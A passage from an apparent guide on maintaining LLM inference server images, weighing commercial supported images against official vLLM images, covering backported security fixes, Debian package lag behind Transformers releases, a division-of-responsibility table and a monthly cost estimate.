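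Commercial suppliers such as Red Hat sell supported inference servers and publish their own security notices. For the LightGlue flaw in Transformers, GitLab links to three Red Hat security updates and a machine-readable Red Hat file listing which products the flaw affects. These suppliers often add a fix to an older version instead of moving customers to a new one, which is useful for a model with fragile custom code. A scanner that checks only version numbers may then report a flaw that the supplier has already fixed, and a file like Red Hat's can prevent this false alarm.

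A maintained package can still be out of date. Debian, a Linux distribution run by volunteers, moved Transformers 5.12.1 into its testing branch on 9 September 2026, the same day Hugging Face released 5.17.0. Version 5.12.1 is in the range affected by CVE-2026-80047, so Debian's package had that flaw unless Debian added the fix separately. Before paying for an image, the engineer should ask how many days fixes usually take, how long each version receives them, and whether they cover Python packages as well as the operating system.

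| Work | Official vLLM image | Commercial image | The engineer's part in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system, Python and GPU libraries | New image with each release | Fixes during the support period | Rebuild on the new base |
| vLLM, PyTorch and Transformers | Usually the next version | Sometimes fixes for an older version | Check that the model still works |
| B's code | Not covered | Usually not covered | Review and repairs |
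| Weights and chat template | Not covered | Perhaps for models on the supplier's own list | Pinning and review |
| GPU driver and network rules | Not covered | Usually not covered | Updates and tests |
| Release and rollback | Not covered | Usually not covered | All of it |

A support contract may also exclude faults in any process that runs custom code, since the supplier can't know what that code changes. It is worth asking the supplier to confirm in writing whether such faults are covered before relying on its help in an emergency.

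Under the assumptions above, a commercial image might save about 3 of the 12.8 hours, mostly on scanner findings and rebuilds. At $100 an hour, that is $300 a month, or $6 for each of the 50 nodes, so a subscription would have to cost less than that to pay for itself through saved time alone. Fixes for older versions are a better reason to buy one, especially if B's code breaks with every upgrade. Another is having somebody to call when a serious flaw appears and the only engineer who knows the image is away.
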